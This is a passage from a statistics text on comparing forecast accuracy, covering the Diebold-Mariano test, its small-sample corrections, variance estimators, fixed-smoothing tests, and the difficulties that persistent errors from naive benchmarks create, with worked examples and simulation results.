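Ashley approached the problem from the other direction by simulating pairs of equally accurate forecasters and recording how uneven their MSEs became by chance. Converted to RMSE ratios, his results for normal errors with no correlation over time give the value that r must fall below to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

| Forecasts scored | Errors of the two forecasters uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
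|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 160 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Correlation between the two forecasts' errors makes an improvement easier to detect, because the shared surprises largely cancel in the comparison. Even so, many published improvements are smaller than these thresholds. Ashley, who also allows for some correlation over time, concludes that a 20 per cent reduction in MSE, an r of 0.89, typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant.

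In the eight-quarter example, the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.94, and the ratio of 0.71 is below the 0.77 threshold in the table's first row, which seems to contradict the example's DM test. The table's thresholds assume normal errors with a fixed correlation. The example doesn't fit that assumption well, because its forecasts were 0.1 or 0.2 points apart in seven quarters and 0.8 apart in the other, so the apparent significance comes more from the assumption than from the data.

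### Testing whole distributions

The same test applies to predictive distributions. The analyst computes the difference between the two forecasters' CRPS in each period and divides the average difference by its standard error. For the eight quarters, whose CRPS ratio is 0.80, the average difference is −0.125, the DM statistic is −1.28 and the p-value is 0.20, nearly the same as for squared errors.

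For a weighted CRPS, the analyst applies the same weights to both forecasters before subtracting one score from the other. The result may depend on the weights. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (Baran and Lerch, 2015) compares two ways of correcting wind forecasts for Germany. One blends two types of distribution, and the other switches between them according to how strong the predicted wind is. The blend was significantly better on the ordinary CRPS (DM = −4.71), but the switching method was significantly better when only thresholds above 10 metres per second counted (DM = 6.32). Both results are valid, and the switching method is the better choice for a user who cares mainly about strong winds.

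Tail weights can also make the test greatly overstate the significance of a difference when the sample contains no extreme outcome. For the two normal inflation forecasts scored earlier on thresholds above 4, the narrower candidate's loss is lower by 0.0144 in every quarter with inflation below 4, but a single outcome of 5 cancels the gain from about twelve such quarters.

In a calm sample, every differential would be −0.0144. The standard deviation would be zero and the DM statistic would be infinite in the candidate's favour, even though the sample included none of the events the score was meant to emphasise. Real forecasts change from quarter to quarter, so the statistic would be finite, but it could still be very large. Before trusting asterisks on a tail-weighted ratio, a reader should check that the evaluation sample includes some outcomes in that tail.

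### Reading asterisks

Most tables replace the DM statistic with asterisks, and the same number of asterisks can stand for different amounts of evidence. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test looks only for an improvement over the benchmark, so it needs a less extreme statistic:

| Usual mark | Level | Two-sided: DM beyond ± | One-sided: DM below |
|---|---|---|---|
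| \* | 10% | 1.64 | −1.28 |
| \*\* | 5% | 1.96 | −1.64 |
| \*\*\* | 1% | 2.58 | −2.33 |

A DM statistic of −1.8 gets two asterisks in a table that uses one-sided tests, but only one in a table that uses two-sided tests. The example's statistic of −1.25 has a one-sided p-value of 0.11, which is slightly too high for an asterisk.

*The out-of-sample R^2* (2023) uses a one-sided test for whether a model beats the mean and a two-sided test for whether two models differ. This is sensible if the researcher chooses the test before seeing the results. Asterisks from a one-sided test for improvement cannot appear on a ratio above one, however much worse the candidate was, so their absence there is uninformative.

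The number of asterisks doesn't measure the size of the gain either. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters results, the economists' ratio to the no-change forecast was 0.77 both one quarter ahead and three quarters ahead, but the gain was less certain at three quarters (p = 0.025, against 0.001 at one quarter).

With enough data, a trivial gain becomes highly significant. Baran and Lerch also compared their blended distribution with a simpler one over 83,220 forecasts. The CRPS fell from 1.045 to 1.030 metres per second, a ratio of 0.986, and DM was −45.10. The DM statistic is probably inflated, because the forecasts cover 228 weather stations on 365 days, and stations in the same country share much of their weather. If all the stations had identical differentials each day, there would be only 365 separate observations and the statistic would shrink to about −3.0. So the improvement is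 very likely real, but few people would notice a gain of 0.015 metres per second. Whether it justifies a more complicated model depends on how much extra effort the model takes, which the test doesn't measure.

### Why a missing asterisk does not mean a tie

A test that fails to reject equality may simply have too little data. One quarter ahead, the economists' ratio to the indirect autoregression was 0.925, with a p-value of 0.443. A reader can turn those two numbers into a rough interval. A two-sided p-value of 0.443 corresponds to a statistic of 0.77. Dividing the logarithm of 0.925 by −0.77 gives a standard error of about 0.10 for log r, and the 95 per cent interval is then about 0.76 to 1.13. (The shortcut works best when r is near one, where the delta method and the DM test nearly agree.)

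The survey could therefore be about as accurate as the autoregression, somewhat worse, or 24 per cent better. To show that two forecasts are practically equal, a study would need an interval that lies entirely within a narrow band around one, such as 0.97 to 1.03.

Exact equality is an odd hypothesis because, as Costantini and Kunst (2011) point out in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, two forecasting methods almost never have precisely the same expected loss. They object to the common practice of keeping a simple benchmark unless a rival beats it significantly, because this strongly favours the benchmark in a small sample.

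Costantini and Kunst used simulations to test the practice of requiring a significant DM test before leaving a simple model for a richer one. In one simulation, they generated series of 100 observations, chose between a simple autoregression and a slightly richer model by comparing their errors over 48 forecasts, and used the chosen model to forecast the last observation. Requiring a significant DM test made the final forecasts worse in almost all the settings they tried. It helped mainly when the simple model was the true one. The two models were nested, which distorts the DM test, but the extra test also often failed to improve accuracy in other designs.

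This is a good argument about choosing a forecast, but a poor reason to drop the test from published comparisons. Someone who needs a forecast for quarter nine and can switch freely should probably use the candidate from the eight-quarter example, despite its p-value of 0.21. A researcher who wants to claim that the candidate is better needs stronger evidence, because readers will take the claim to apply beyond those eight quarters.

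### Forecasts or models?

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) complains about how researchers were using the test he helped develop. He writes that it was intended for comparing forecasts and remains useful for that, but was never intended for comparing models.

The distinction depends on whether the researcher has the models or only their forecasts. Researchers can't inspect or refit the methods of the economists who answer the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They have only the forecasts and errors, which are all the DM test needs. A researcher comparing two regressions has the models and can fit them to the whole history. Many such researchers instead make a pseudo-out-of-sample comparison, in which they refit the models with the data up to each of a series of past dates, forecast the next period, and then run a DM test on the errors.

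Diebold argues that there are simpler and more compelling ways to compare models using the full sample. The drawback of holding back data is clear when a researcher with decades of observations judges models on only the last few years. He also challenges the intuition that pseudo-out-of-sample comparisons are the only or best way to judge a model. Researchers can still overfit in these comparisons, which are meant to prevent it, because they have usually seen the held-back outcomes and can keep adjusting a model until its ratio falls below one.

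Despite his objection, the test can still be valid when models produced the forecasts. A central bank choosing between two forecasting systems, each with its own estimation errors, may care only about which forecasts are more accurate, and the DM test compares their accuracy directly. A significant result would support using one system's forecasts, but it would not establish that the equations behind them describe the economy better.

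## Short samples and serially correlated errors

The DM statistic for the eight-quarter example used the ordinary standard deviation of the loss differential. At longer horizons the test needs an estimate of the long-run variance instead. With only a few dozen forecasts, that estimate is often too low, so the test rejects equal accuracy more often than it should.

### Why forecast errors overlap

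Suppose an economist forecasts unemployment four quarters ahead. The forecast issued in the first quarter of 2007 is for the first quarter of 2008, and it misses any surprises in the four quarters after it is issued. The forecast issued one quarter later, for the second quarter of 2008, misses the surprises from three of the same quarters, so if the first forecast is too low, the second probably is too.

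Write ε for the surprise in each quarter. If surprises have permanent effects, the error of the best possible forecast is

e(t+h) = ε(t+1) + ε(t+2) + … + ε(t+h).

The next error drops ε(t+1) and adds ε(t+h+1), so consecutive errors share h − 1 surprises. Errors j periods apart share h − j surprises and have a correlation of (h − j)/h, which reaches zero at j = h. If the effects of a surprise change over time, the correlations differ, but they are still zero from j = h onward.

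Even a good forecaster's errors can be correlated in this way, because nobody can use a surprise before it arrives. Correlation that lasts for h periods or more usually means that the forecasts left some information unused. Shin and Schor list misspecified models and coefficient estimation among the causes of this longer correlation.

Coroneo and Iacone's (2024) euro-area inflation forecasts show both kinds. Their model predicts inflation from its own latest value, and they evaluate it on the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. The table gives the correlation between one quarter's value and the next.

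| Quarters ahead | Errors, from overlap alone (permanent surprises) | Observed errors | Observed squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The DM test depends on the correlation of the losses, which is usually weaker than that of the errors. For normal errors, the correlation between two squared errors is the square of the correlation between the errors. At four quarters ahead, the correlation between squared errors would then be 0.74, close to the observed 0.69.

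### What 40 quarters are worth

Suppose the differential has a correlation of ρ with its value one period earlier, ρ² with its value two periods earlier, and so on. Its long-run variance is then its ordinary variance multiplied by

1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + … = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

Dividing P by this factor gives an effective sample size, the number of independent differentials that would determine the average equally well:

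effective sample size = P × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

With 40 quarters and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the effective sample size is about 13. The correct standard error is √3 times the one that ignores the correlation, so a DM statistic of −2.5 computed with the uncorrected standard error should have been −1.4. The effective sample size would be 24 with ρ = 0.25 and about six with ρ = 0.75.

The same calculation applies when the correlation comes only from overlapping forecast horizons. If two forecasters' errors are normal and follow the permanent-surprise pattern at four quarters ahead, the differential has correlations of 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06 at the first three lags. The factor is then 2.75, so 40 quarters carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. Scoring only every fourth forecast would remove the overlap but leave ten forecasts, losing about a third of that information.

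These calculations treat the correlations as known. In practice, the analyst must estimate them from the same 40 quarters.

### The original variance estimate

Diebold and Mariano's estimate uses the fact that overlap ends after h − 1 lags:

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁).

Here γ̂₀ is the sample variance of d, and γ̂ⱼ is its sample autocovariance at lag j, found by multiplying each deviation from the average by the deviation j periods later, adding up the products and dividing by P.

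In a short sample this estimate tends to be too small. Deviations from a sample average always sum to zero, so γ̂₀ plus twice all the sample autocovariances is exactly zero, whatever the true correlations are. Each extra lag therefore tends to drag the estimate towards zero. If the differentials are really uncorrelated, the expected estimate is the true variance multiplied by

(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P.

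In *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) proposed multiplying the DM statistic by the square root of this fraction. They also replaced the normal critical values with the slightly larger ones from Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom.

At h = 1 the fraction is (P − 1)/P, and the corrected test is the textbook t-test. For the eight-quarter example, the correction changes the DM statistic from −1.25 to −1.17 and raises the p-value from 0.21 to 0.28. The other rows of this table use the same eight differentials but treat the forecasts as if they had longer horizons.

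| Horizon | σ̂² | DM (p from normal) | Corrected DM (p from t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −1.25 (0.21) | −1.17 (0.28) |
| 2 | 0.272 | −1.50 (0.13) | −1.22 (0.26) |
| 3 | 0.110 | −2.37 (0.02) | −1.62 (0.15) |
| 4 | −0.065 | None | None |

At h = 3 the candidate's advantage is significant under the uncorrected test, although the differentials haven't changed. Quarter five is far below the average and all the other quarters are above it, so the products of its deviation with theirs are negative and lower the estimated variance. At h = 4 the estimated variance is negative, so the test statistic can't be computed.

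Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters answer before the current quarter is over, so surprises in five quarters can affect the errors of their four-quarter-ahead forecasts. For 40 such forecasts, h is 5 and the correction factor is 0.89. An uncorrected DM statistic must be beyond ±2.28, instead of ±1.96, to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Variance estimates are often negative in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasters 10,000 times for each setting. For forecasts six periods ahead with uncorrelated errors, the estimate was negative in 42 per cent of samples of eight and 22 per cent of samples of 16. With strongly correlated errors, the shares were 37 and 12 per cent. In a simulation modelled on a published study of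 euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts 12 quarters ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically rejects equal accuracy. They expected such estimates to be rare. With eight forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this rule makes a test at the 10 per cent level reject a true null hypothesis more than 45 per cent of the time. Treating a negative estimate as a failure to reject is much safer, but it reduces the test's power.

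The corrected test is still a good choice for forecasts one period ahead, if the differentials aren't correlated for some other reason. In the same simulations it rejected a true null 8.5 per cent of the time with eight forecasts and 9.1 per cent with 16, close to the intended 10. It was also more powerful than the alternatives they tried. But eight forecasts are so few that it detected a true RMSE ratio of 0.29 only 71 per cent of the time. With 64 forecasts, it had about the same chance of detecting a ratio of 0.71. (The two forecasters' errors were independent of each other, which makes differences harder to detect than they usually are in practice.)

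### Newey-West weights

The econometricians Whitney Newey and Kenneth West solved the problem of negative estimates by giving less weight to longer lags:

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/M) γ̂ⱼ, for j from 1 to M − 1.

With a bandwidth of M = 4, the first three autocovariances have weights of ¾, ½ and ¼. In the last row of the eight-quarter table, these weights change the variance estimate from −0.065 to 0.178 and give a DM statistic of −1.86. The weighted estimate can't be negative, but here it is still less than half the ordinary variance.

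The weights also bias the estimate of the long-run variance downward when the differentials are positively correlated. A common rule sets the bandwidth M to 4(P/100)^(2/9), rounded up, which is 4 for 40 quarters. If ρ is 0.5, the true long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance, but the weighted sum of the true autocovariances is only 2.06 times the ordinary variance. The standard error would therefore be about 17 per cent too small even if every autocovariance were estimated perfectly. Raising M to 9 increases the multiple to 2.56.

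For a long horizon, the rule may include too few lags to cover the overlap between forecast errors. With 75 forecasts it gives M = 4, which uses only three of the 11 lags at which errors overlap when forecasting 12 periods ahead.

Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, tested a similar textbook rule on regressions with 200 observations, more than most macroeconomic forecast comparisons have. Tests at the 5 per cent level rejected a true null 11.4 per cent of the time when ρ was 0.5 and 18.0 per cent when ρ was 0.7.

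Researchers sometimes mix these remedies. Agyekum and Obese use Newey-West weights up to lag h − 1 and then apply the 1997 correction. Harvey and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't apply to the weighted estimate, because its formula assumes equal weights. The mistake is minor with slightly more than 200 months of data, where the correction factor is about 0.94 at 12 months ahead, but it would matter more with 40 months.

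### Wide bandwidths with larger critical values

A wider bandwidth reduces the bias of the variance estimate but makes it noisier, because it uses more autocovariances that are estimated poorly. The normal critical value of 1.96 doesn't account for this noise, so fixed-smoothing methods combine a wide bandwidth with a larger critical value.

The best-known version, fixed-b, keeps the Newey-West weights. Lazarus and colleagues recommend a bandwidth of 1.3√P, rounded up. The critical value depends on b = M/P, the bandwidth as a share of the sample. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level it is

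1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

For 40 quarters, M is 9, b is 0.225 and the critical value is 2.64. For 1,000 observations, M is 42 and the critical value falls to 2.09, so the adjustment matters mainly in short samples.

Lazarus and colleagues chose the recommended bandwidth by minimising a weighted sum of squared size distortion and squared power loss. They put nine-tenths of the weight on size and used a series with a ρ of 0.7. In their example with 200 observations, a bandwidth equal to the whole sample controlled size well but reduced power by up to 23 percentage points, compared with 3 for the textbook rule. A researcher more worried about missing a real improvement could justify a narrower bandwidth.

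Other fixed-smoothing tests estimate the variance from slow waves instead of autocovariances. Slow movements in d are the ones that fail to cancel out in its average, so their strength shows how uncertain the average is. The cosine test computes

λ̂ⱼ = √(2/P) Σ dₜ cos[πj(t − ½)/P]

for j = 1 to B, where B is 0.4P^(2/3) rounded down, and averages the squares λ̂ⱼ² to get σ̂². The periodogram test is similar but uses sines as well as cosines, at m frequencies, with m equal to the cube root of P rounded down. Their critical values come from t distributions with B and 2m degrees of freedom. With 40 quarters these are only 4 and 6, and the critical values are 2.78 and 2.45.

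The block test is the easiest to do by hand. The analyst divides the sample into, say, five consecutive blocks, averages d within each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the five averages. If the blocks are long enough, most of the correlation is between neighbouring quarters in the same block, so the averages are nearly independent. The critical value is again 2.78, because five averages leave four degrees of freedom.

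### How often the tests reject a true null

Shin and Schor compared these tests in simulations where one forecaster always predicts zero and the other predicts the average of the last R outcomes. The series has a small positive mean, which they set so that ignoring it reduces accuracy as much as estimating it imprecisely. The two forecasters therefore have equal expected squared errors, and a test at the 5 per cent level should reject equality 5 per cent of the time. Because each rolling average shares most of its data with the next, the differentials stay correlated for up to R − 1 periods.

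They ran 5,000 replications for each combination of settings. These are the rejection rates, in per cent, averaged over values of R from 25 to 175:

| Test | P = 75, h = 1 | P = 75, h = 3 | P = 75, h = 12 | P = 1,000, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Newey-West, narrow bandwidth | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
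| Newey-West, wide bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Fixed-b (same wide bandwidth) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Cosine | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Five blocks | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

With 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the original test rejects a true null 16 per cent of the time, and the 1997 correction removes only about half of the excess over 5 per cent. The fixed-b test rejects close to 5 per cent of the time. The fourth and fifth rows use the same statistic and differ only in the critical value, so a wide bandwidth alone does not correct the over-rejection.

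The original test seems to fail at this horizon mostly because it estimates 11 autocovariances from 75 observations. It also ignores correlation beyond lag h − 1, but Shin and Schor ran a second design in which the correlation ends at that lag, as the test assumes, and the test still rejected 15.5 per cent of the time.

The fixed-smoothing tests can also reject too often. In the first design, with 25 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the fixed-b test rejected about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the original test. In the second design, the five-block test rejected more than 9 per cent of the time at the two shorter horizons, even with 1,000 forecasts.

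To compare power fairly, Shin and Schor set each test's critical value so that the test rejected a true null exactly 5 per cent of the time. They then made the rolling average too short, so that predicting zero was truly better. With 75 forecasts one period ahead, the tests detected this only 9 to 13 per cent of the time. The fixed-b test was at the top of that range and the original test near the bottom, so better control of size did not reduce power.

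Those figures are very low, but the improvement was tiny. With h = 1, the set-up implies a true RMSE ratio between 0.983 and 0.987. With 1,000 forecasts, the fixed-b test detected the improvement 81 per cent of the time. A larger improvement would be easier to detect, but a study with 75 forecasts is unlikely to confirm a gain of 1 or 2 per cent.

### Seven tests of the same 40 quarters

The choice of test can determine the result in real data. Shin and Schor compared forecasts of current-quarter US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast over 2007 to 2016. A negative test statistic indicates that the survey was more accurate.

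| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value (±) | Rejects equality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | −2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | −2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Newey-West, narrow bandwidth | −2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Fixed-b | −2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine | −1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Periodogram | −1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Five blocks | −2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The Newey-West and fixed-b statistics are almost identical, so the tests disagree only because their critical values differ. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results in such cases, because the standard tests reject too often in small samples.

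That is sensible advice, but "no" in the last column doesn't mean that the survey had no advantage. Three of the four fixed-smoothing tests would reject equality at the 10 per cent level, all but the cosine test (p = 0.14). The evidence for the survey is moderate, although the original test's p-value of 0.005 makes it look overwhelming.

Shin and Schor's software also plots how the fixed-b result changes with the bandwidth. For each bandwidth M, the software simulates series that resemble the observed differentials, estimates the size distortion and the greatest loss of power, and marks whether the test rejects equality. For output growth, the test rejects only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3, and not at the default of 9. For unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, it rejects at every bandwidth.

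Coroneo and Iacone had already applied these methods to the survey in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (2020), and Shin and Schor reproduced all their statistics. With a bandwidth of 6, the statistic for current-quarter output growth is −2.19, which is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the 5 per cent level.

Their forecasts of current-quarter unemployment for 2007 to 2016 show why a test for non-overlapping forecasts can still go wrong. The original test uses only the ordinary variance and gives −2.83. But the differential had a correlation of 0.665 with its value one quarter earlier and 0.298 with its value two quarters earlier. Allowing for this correlation reduces the statistic to −1.81, which isn't significant even at the 10 per cent level. This implies a long-run variance about 2.4 times the ordinary one, so the 40 quarters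 gave roughly as much information about the mean differential as 16 independent quarters would. Most of the correlation came from the no-change benchmark, whose errors had a first-order correlation of 0.698, against 0.258 for the survey's.

Fixed-smoothing methods don't always weaken the evidence. For unemployment four quarters ahead in the same decade, the statistic moved from −2.19 to −2.42 and stayed significant at the 5 per cent level under the fixed-b test.

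### When accuracy changes during the sample

A shift in the mean of the differential inflates the estimated variance, as the previous section explained, and a wide bandwidth makes this worse. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (Casini, Deng and Perron, 2021) shows that such a shift makes the sample autocovariances too high at every lag, and a wide bandwidth includes more of these lags.

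Suppose the candidate's average differential is −0.4 for the first 20 quarters and zero for the next 20, with independent noise whose standard deviation is 0.5. The overall average is −0.2, which is 2.5 standard errors below zero if the standard error reflects only the noise. But the standard formulas measure all deviations from −0.2, so the first half looks like a long run of low values and the second like a long run of high ones. With the expected autocovariances, the test statistic is about −2.0 at a bandwidth of 4 and about −1.7 at a bandwidth of 9. The critical values are 1.96 and 2.64, so the test would barely reject equality at the smaller bandwidth and would not come close at the larger one.

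Harvey, Leybourne and Zu address this by subtracting a local average from d before estimating its variance. Casini and colleagues favour an estimator that also avoids mixing data from different regimes. Both approaches are attractive in a long sample, but in 40 quarters it may be impossible to distinguish a run of positively correlated noise from a shift in the mean.

This makes it harder to interpret the results for 2007 to 2016, a decade that began with a financial crisis. The standard tests may have exaggerated the survey's advantage, but the fixed-smoothing tests may have understated it if that advantage was concentrated in the crisis. A chart of the differential over time would help readers judge which is more likely.

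### What to report

A study with a short evaluation sample should report P, h, the dates and the first few autocorrelations of the loss differential next to each ratio. For forecasts one period ahead with little autocorrelation, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold test is simple and works well. For longer horizons or correlated differentials, a fixed-smoothing test is a better default. The same applies to the CRPS. *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2024) found that fixed-smoothing tests also have the correct size for predictive distributions when there are few observations.

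The author should name the variance estimator, the bandwidth and the critical value, because "Diebold-Mariano test" could refer to any of the seven tests in the table. It is best to choose them before seeing the results, since a researcher who tries all seven can usually find one that supports the preferred conclusion. Showing the result at several bandwidths makes this kind of selection harder to hide.

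For the eight-quarter example, an adequate report would include r = 0.71, P = 8, h = 1, a first autocorrelation of −0.16 for d, and a corrected DM of −1.17 with p = 0.28. The 95 per cent interval for the average differential is −0.84 to 0.28 squared percentage points, and a single quarter accounts for 86 per cent of the observed advantage.

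## Naive benchmarks with long-lasting errors

A constant forecast of 2 per cent inflation will miss in the same direction for as long as inflation stays below 2 per cent. Coroneo and Iacone include this forecast, which represents the inflation target, as a benchmark in their euro-area study. Inflation averaged 0.77 percentage points below 2 per cent over their 44 quarters. The error of a constant forecast is inflation minus a constant, so it is exactly as persistent as inflation, with a correlation of 0.93 from one quarter to the next.

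The candidate is the small autoregression from the previous section, refitted each quarter to the latest ten years of data. One quarter ahead, its squared errors had almost no autocorrelation, but the loss differential between it and the benchmark, the 2 per cent forecast, had an autocorrelation of 0.86. The standard deviation of the squared errors was 1.59 for the benchmark and 0.13 for the candidate, so nearly all the movement in the differential came from the benchmark.

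A naive benchmark's errors can stay correlated long after the forecast horizons stop overlapping, unlike those of a good forecaster. Diebold regards errors that wander without limit as an extreme case. Coroneo and Iacone reply that researchers often use his test to compare forecasts with naive benchmarks, whose errors can come close to that extreme.

### What happens near a unit root

Suppose each quarter's deviation of d from its true mean μ is ρ times the previous deviation plus a new shock. If ρ is one, the series has a unit root, so shocks never fade and d wanders instead of returning to μ. Whether a smaller ρ is "near" one depends on the length of the sample. With ρ = 0.95, about a tenth of a shock from the first quarter is still present in the 44th, but in a sample of 440 quarters it would be negligible long before the end.

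When d has a unit root, its sample mean doesn't converge as data accumulate. If d starts at zero and its shocks have a standard deviation of one, the standard deviation of its mean rises from 3.7 over 40 quarters to 7.3 over 160. For independent observations with a standard deviation of one, it would fall from 0.16 to 0.08.

A narrow bandwidth leaves out most of the autocovariances, which makes the standard error much too small. Coroneo and Iacone prove that near a unit root the DM statistic then grows roughly in proportion to √(P/M), even when the two forecasts are equally accurate. Quadrupling the sample size P without changing the bandwidth M would roughly double the typical statistic, so more data would make a false rejection more likely.

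Setting the bandwidth to a fixed share of the sample stops this growth. But the statistic still exceeds the fixed-b critical values too often, so false rejections can remain frequent. The statistic also has the same large-sample distribution whatever the true gap μ is, because μ stays fixed while the random variation in the average increases as the sample grows. In large samples, the test therefore cannot distinguish a true null from a false one.

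Power starts to fall well before this point. With shocks of a given size and a good estimate of the long-run variance, the expected DM statistic is proportional to (1 − ρ)μ√P. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 cuts the statistic to a fifth of its value, and the study would need 25 times as many quarters to offset the loss.

### A simulation with 50 forecasts

Coroneo and Iacone checked the theory with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting. The outcome is a constant, plus a predictor whose correlation with its own previous value is φ, plus noise. The candidate uses the predictor but leaves out the constant, while the benchmark always forecasts the constant. The candidate's squared errors are independent over time, so all the persistence comes from the benchmark.

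The table shows how often the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level with P = 50, a bandwidth of 7 (√P rounded down), and fixed-b critical values. When the candidate is better, its MSE is 1 lower than the benchmark's in every row. The autocorrelations (for equally accurate forecasts) and RMSE ratios follow from the design.

| Persistence of predictor (φ) | Autocorrelation of d | Rejections, equal accuracy | True RMSE ratio, candidate better | Rejections, candidate better |
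|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.71 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.76 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 12% | 0.86 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 23% | 0.92 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 38% | 0.95 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 71% | 0.99 | 71% |

At φ = 0.8 the test rejects equal accuracy more often when the forecasts are equally accurate than when they are not. Below that row, it rejects about as often in both cases, so the rise in the last column doesn't mean that the test has regained power.

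Power also falls because the benchmark's losses vary more when the predictor it omits is more persistent. The predictor's shocks have the same size in every row, so greater persistence moves it further from its mean. Between φ = 0 and φ = 0.8, this extra variability alone would reduce the expected DM statistic from 2.9 to 1.2 in absolute value. The autocorrelation reduces it further, to 0.75. In practice the two problems tend to occur together, since a benchmark that omits a slow-moving influence has errors that are both large and long-lasting.

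### Euro-area inflation, 2010 to 2020

Coroneo and Iacone's second benchmark is the average inflation rate of the past ten years. It adapts so slowly that its errors are nearly as persistent as those of the constant forecast. The ratios below come from the average squared errors in their paper, with the signs of the differentials reversed to match the convention here.

| Quarters ahead | Autoregression MSE | Ten-year average MSE | RMSE ratio | Mean of d | Median of d | Autocorrelation of d |
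|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 0.37 | −0.835 | −0.261 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 1.017 | 0.59 | −0.667 | −0.067 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 1.094 | 0.81 | −0.384 | 0.003 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1.312 | 1.191 | 1.05 | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.65 |

Four quarters ahead, the median differential is almost exactly zero, so the autoregression was more accurate in only about half the quarters. Its ratio is 0.81 because its gains in accuracy in those quarters were larger than its losses in the others. With so much autocorrelation, the large gains were probably concentrated in a few episodes.

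A ratio of 0.59 over eleven years looks decisive, but whether it is significant depends on the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth | DM statistic, two quarters ahead | 5% critical value (±) | Rejects equality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.84 | 2.10 | Yes |
| 3 | −2.42 | 2.16 | Yes |
| 6 | −1.92 | 2.37 | No |
| 44 | −3.77 | 4.81 | No |

The critical values come from the fixed-b formula in the previous section. The common textbook rule would set the bandwidth at 4, which falls between the last rejection and the first failure to reject. Coroneo and Iacone discard the results for the narrowest bandwidths because these are the most prone to false rejections, and they advise caution even at 6.

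The verdict is fragile because the effective sample is small. With an autocorrelation of 0.85, 44 quarters carry about as much information about the mean as four independent observations. Five may be more accurate, because the observed autocorrelations fade slightly faster than the formula assumes, but short samples tend to understate autocorrelation. With the two-quarter autocorrelation of 0.83, the standard error of the mean differential is about 0.58, so the mean of −0.667 is only 1.2 standard errors below zero.

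Even the ratio of 0.37 one quarter ahead is open to dispute. It is significant at the 5 per cent level at all four bandwidths, but not in the periodogram tests that use one, two or three frequencies. Coroneo and Iacone suspect that those tests lack power. They seem right about 2010 to 2020, when the autoregression was plainly more accurate, but four or five independent observations are very little evidence about how the two methods compare on average.

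### When a worse benchmark is harder to beat

A significant result for a candidate may therefore be harder to get against a poor benchmark than against a good one. In this invented example, the candidate has an MSE of 0.4 over 40 quarters.

| Benchmark | Its MSE | RMSE ratio | Standard deviation of d | Autocorrelation of d | Effective quarters | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | −2.5 |
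| Naive | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 3.2 | −0.9 |

In squared error, the candidate's advantage over the naive benchmark is three times its advantage over the competent one, but the standard error is more than eight times as large. In a published table, the ratio of 0.82 against the competent benchmark would have asterisks, while the ratio of 0.63 against the naive one would have none. A reader could easily conclude that the candidate had beaten only the competent benchmark.

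Coroneo and Iacone call this feature of the test perverse, but it isn't inevitable, and their own data show the opposite. The constant 2 per cent forecast was less accurate than the ten-year average, and the evidence against it was stronger. Two quarters ahead, with a bandwidth of 6, the DM statistic was −2.50 against the constant forecast and −1.92 against the average. The loss differentials were about equally persistent, but the candidate's advantage was 60 per cent larger over the constant forecast than over the average, while the standard deviation of the differential was only 30 per cent larger. A less accurate benchmark is harder to beat in the test only when it increases the standard error by a larger percentage than it increases the candidate's advantage.

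### Checks, better benchmarks and longer samples

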